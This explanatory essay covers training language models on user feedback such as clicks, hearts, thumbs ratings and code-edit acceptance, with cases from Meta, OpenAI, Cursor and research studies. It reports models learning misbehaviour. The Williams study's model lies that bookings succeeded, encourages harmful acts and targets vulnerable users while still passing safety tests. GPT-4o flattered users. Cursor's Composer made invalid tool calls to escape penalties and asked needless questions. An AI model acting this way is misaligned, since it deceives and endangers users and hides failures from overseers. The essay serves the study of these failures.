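Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. An advertiser types in one version, a language model suggests others, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. The tool's first model was trained only to imitate well-written examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the next model, AdLlama, on click rates.

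Meta already had suitable data, because many advertisers had tried several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. The researchers paired these texts and labeled the one with the higher CTR as preferred. As in InstructGPT, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a small Llama model against it. They added a length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. They also tried a reward model that predicted CTR directly, as Bing's click predictor did, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

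Each label reflects the behavior of thousands of people, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons were made by one person. But Meta's delivery system favors the texts that do best, so the two texts in a pair may have reached different kinds of people, which only randomization would rule out.

In a randomized live test over ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. AdLlama raised the CTR from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative increase of 6.7 percent, for which the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations also gave the delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may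 have come from better selection instead of better writing.

AdLlama learned from a single batch of old clicks, without exploration, and was not retrained on the results of its own ads. Its main safeguard was that advertisers had to approve every text, much as MSN's editors approved every article. Neither the advertisers nor the editors had a strong reason to reject a headline that attracts clicks and then disappoints. Purchases would be a better reward, but Jiang and colleagues found them too rare to train on.

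Newer systems learn from how people respond to their output. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of the shopping site Taobao and learns from click rates every day. In a ten-day live test, the daily updates raised the click rate. In a separate 30-day test of the whole system, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.3 percent and seven-day retention by 3.7 percent. *SalesLoop* (2026), which describes a system for ranking sales leads, reports a 160-day test in which sales rose by 4.7 percent in one province and 8.7 percent in another. Purchases are stronger evidence than clicks, because a misleading suggestion is less likely to lead to a purchase than to a click.

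### Hearts as a reward

People who use Meta's chat assistant can press on a reply to add a heart, though only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that Meta chose hearts partly because they were more strongly linked to retention than thumbs-up. When a new user gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of first-day replies, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent higher for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who like the assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

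The researchers trained a language model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. The model is essentially a click predictor, and the researchers say they drew on the long history of learning from clicks, views and likes in recommender systems.

Users give hearts to replies in separate conversations, whereas raters compare two replies to the same prompt. A predictor might therefore learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. To check this, the researchers took a public set of comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3 percent less accurate at ranking replies than one trained on pairs.

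Meta's researchers then used the predictor to score replies from ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes, measured in live tests, in how often users gave hearts. Scoring fresh replies with a model is the direct method of off-policy evaluation, and it worked very well here. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to get hearts, so none had learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

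Meta next trained a large Llama model on three rewards at once. Two were ordinary RLHF reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from paid annotators. The third was the heart predictor, which had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions of the model. Meta also applied a KL penalty. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted heart score | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
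|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18 and 33 percent. Both figures are within the margins of error of the live gains, which run from 1 to 19 percent and from 19 to 37 percent. So people did give more hearts, and the predictor remained fairly accurate even after Meta had trained a model to raise its scores.

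Training on hearts caused problems because people often use one to end a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, and the version that gave hearts the most weight said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If they double the chance of a heart, raising their share of replies from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase the heart rate by only about 2 percent. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

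The version with the highest weight did best on hearts in the live test, but its annotator-based helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the moderate version. The researchers also read the replies and noticed the goodbyes. They preferred the moderate version and suggest that future training should reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

### Meta's chat characters

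*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta product, in which people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Here engagement was the explicit goal. The team built 15 versions of the model and released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, each with a seven-day live test. Seven of the eight raised both of the team's main measures, "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the product, and "depth", which reflects how much they used it if they used it at all. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

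The team followed a cycle like the Decision Service's, but each new version took weeks instead of minutes. Fresh data mattered here too. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6 percent. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5 percent of the time on September's data, but only 57.2 percent on October's. Later reward models did about as well on the September data, which suggests that the old judgments remained valid but did not cover the new conversations.

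Despite the goal, annotators' comparisons remained the main reward. The team also trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions.
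- They often give it at the end of a chat, when flattery is common.
- Some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others, so a predictor can do well by recognizing a romantic role-play without judging the reply.
- The predictors respond too much to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The team used the predictions only to help choose good replies for the model to imitate.

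Relying on annotators did not prevent reward hacking. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, while one trained on internal conversations scored it higher in only 43.7 percent. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also used too many emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

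The live test of version 12 revealed a problem that a reward model had missed, the reverse of what happened with hearts, where the annotators' reward model revealed a problem that the live heart rate could not. But the live test could show only whether people used the product more. The quality measures that Nie and colleagues list include preachiness and unnecessary refusals but not flattery or emotional dependence, so a version that made lonely people more dependent on their characters could have passed as an improvement.

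### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training already combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the update had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

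Other accounts emphasize the ratings more. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That investigation, for *The New York Times*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. None of these accounts includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so OpenAI's more cautious explanation seems safer.

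Training a model on approval is likely to make it sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies also increased people's trust in the model.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. Bing had relied on return visits to detect changes that only appeared to improve the product, but flattery can make a product worse and still bring people back.

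OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had started discussing its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the live test had responded well to it, and complaints began almost immediately.

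The update combined RLHF's main reward signal and reinforcement learning with two practices familiar from news sites, learning from users' reactions and testing new versions on live traffic. The live test failed to catch the model's flattery because flattery also raised the test's scores, which included thumbs ratings and return visits. Only the people who checked the model by talking to it and using their judgment noticed the problem before release. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgments block a release even when live tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

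The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that continued through the spring and summer.

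In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a company memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This kind of pressure acts like Krueger and colleagues' second layer of learning, because it selects for whatever brings users back.

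### Manipulating a few users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, a controlled study had shown that the effects of training on users' ratings could go much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that had already received safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones, then collected new ratings.

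In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model tended to get a low rating when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval. A user's rating is a poor check when the user cannot see what the model did or will not feel the consequences until later.

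At first, all the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded such encouragement. The researchers then made only 2 percent of users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to identify them from the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. It still did this when the researchers removed the explicit hint that these users were gullible.

A contextual bandit is good at this kind of personalization. Suppose flattery raises approval from 40 to 90 percent among a vulnerable 2 percent of users and lowers it from 70 to 30 percent among the rest. Flattering everyone would reduce overall approval by about 38 percentage points. But a policy that can tell the two groups apart can flatter only the vulnerable group and raise overall approval by 1 point, which would look like a small improvement in a live test.

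The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it raised the model's scores on standard tests, making the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used a stronger model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

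Using paid raters offers some protection against manipulation, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply and can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. When users judge the replies, the model has much more information about them from their own messages.

The study shows that this training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated ratings were unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that sycophancy by the user and by the model reinforced each other in human conversations. Simulated users, however, were more sycophantic from the start, and the model became less sycophantic in response. This difference grows over long conversations, so it is a smaller concern for the one- and two-turn exchanges that Williams and colleagues used.

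### Cursor Tab and the 25 percent threshold

The code editor Cursor learns from reactions that are better evidence of whether an output was useful. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. The model behind it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

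A reward of 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for anything else would teach the model to interrupt constantly, because a bad suggestion would cost nothing. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

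This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show only the first. A company that wanted a threshold of 40 percent would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

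In 2022, GitHub Copilot was using an earlier approach, which left the language model unchanged and added a filter. A simple model with 11 inputs scored each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. The filter resembles a click predictor that decides whether to show an ad. Cursor instead trains the language model itself with a policy gradient method, the family that includes REINFORCE and PPO.

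Such methods need data from the current policy. YouTube corrected older data with importance weights, but Cursor avoids most of the problem by releasing each new version to users and collecting fresh reactions. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which is very fast for a language model, though slower than MSN's five-minute updates.

The resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. This implies that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent, so programmers benefit mostly from fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

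As on Hsu's news page, a model can wrongly learn to stay silent in some situation, and its silence gets no reactions that could correct the mistake. The model samples its actions at random, so it will still sometimes make a suggestion, but less often as it becomes more confident.

### Two ways that Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was also training Composer on users' reactions and could release a new version every five hours. Before each release, engineers run the model on a set of coding tests to check that it has not become noticeably worse.

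In live tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Edit survival is a better measure than a heart reaction, because programmers usually run the code and have a reason to remove an edit that fails. However, an edit with an unnoticed security flaw can still survive.

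Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 20 percent, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

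The Decision Service also had to turn missing feedback into zeros, but on MSN the policy had no way to make a record disappear.

The other problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

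A neutral reward for doing nothing had worked for Tab because a programmer loses very little when it makes no suggestion. When Composer asks an unnecessary question, the programmer has to stop and answer it, and still has no code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for programming, where a failure usually becomes obvious. GPT-4o's users also complained, but only after many users in the live test had approved of the flattery. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to take on longer tasks, where users will give feedback less often but will judge a finished result.

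User feedback has not replaced other training, even at Cursor. The company attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to larger-scale training, more advanced training environments and new learning methods (Chowdhry 2026, *Cursor*).

Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked too few follow-up questions because people rarely reward a reply that leaves the conversation unfinished, while Cursor's Composer asked too many clarifying questions because asking one protected it from a bad rating.
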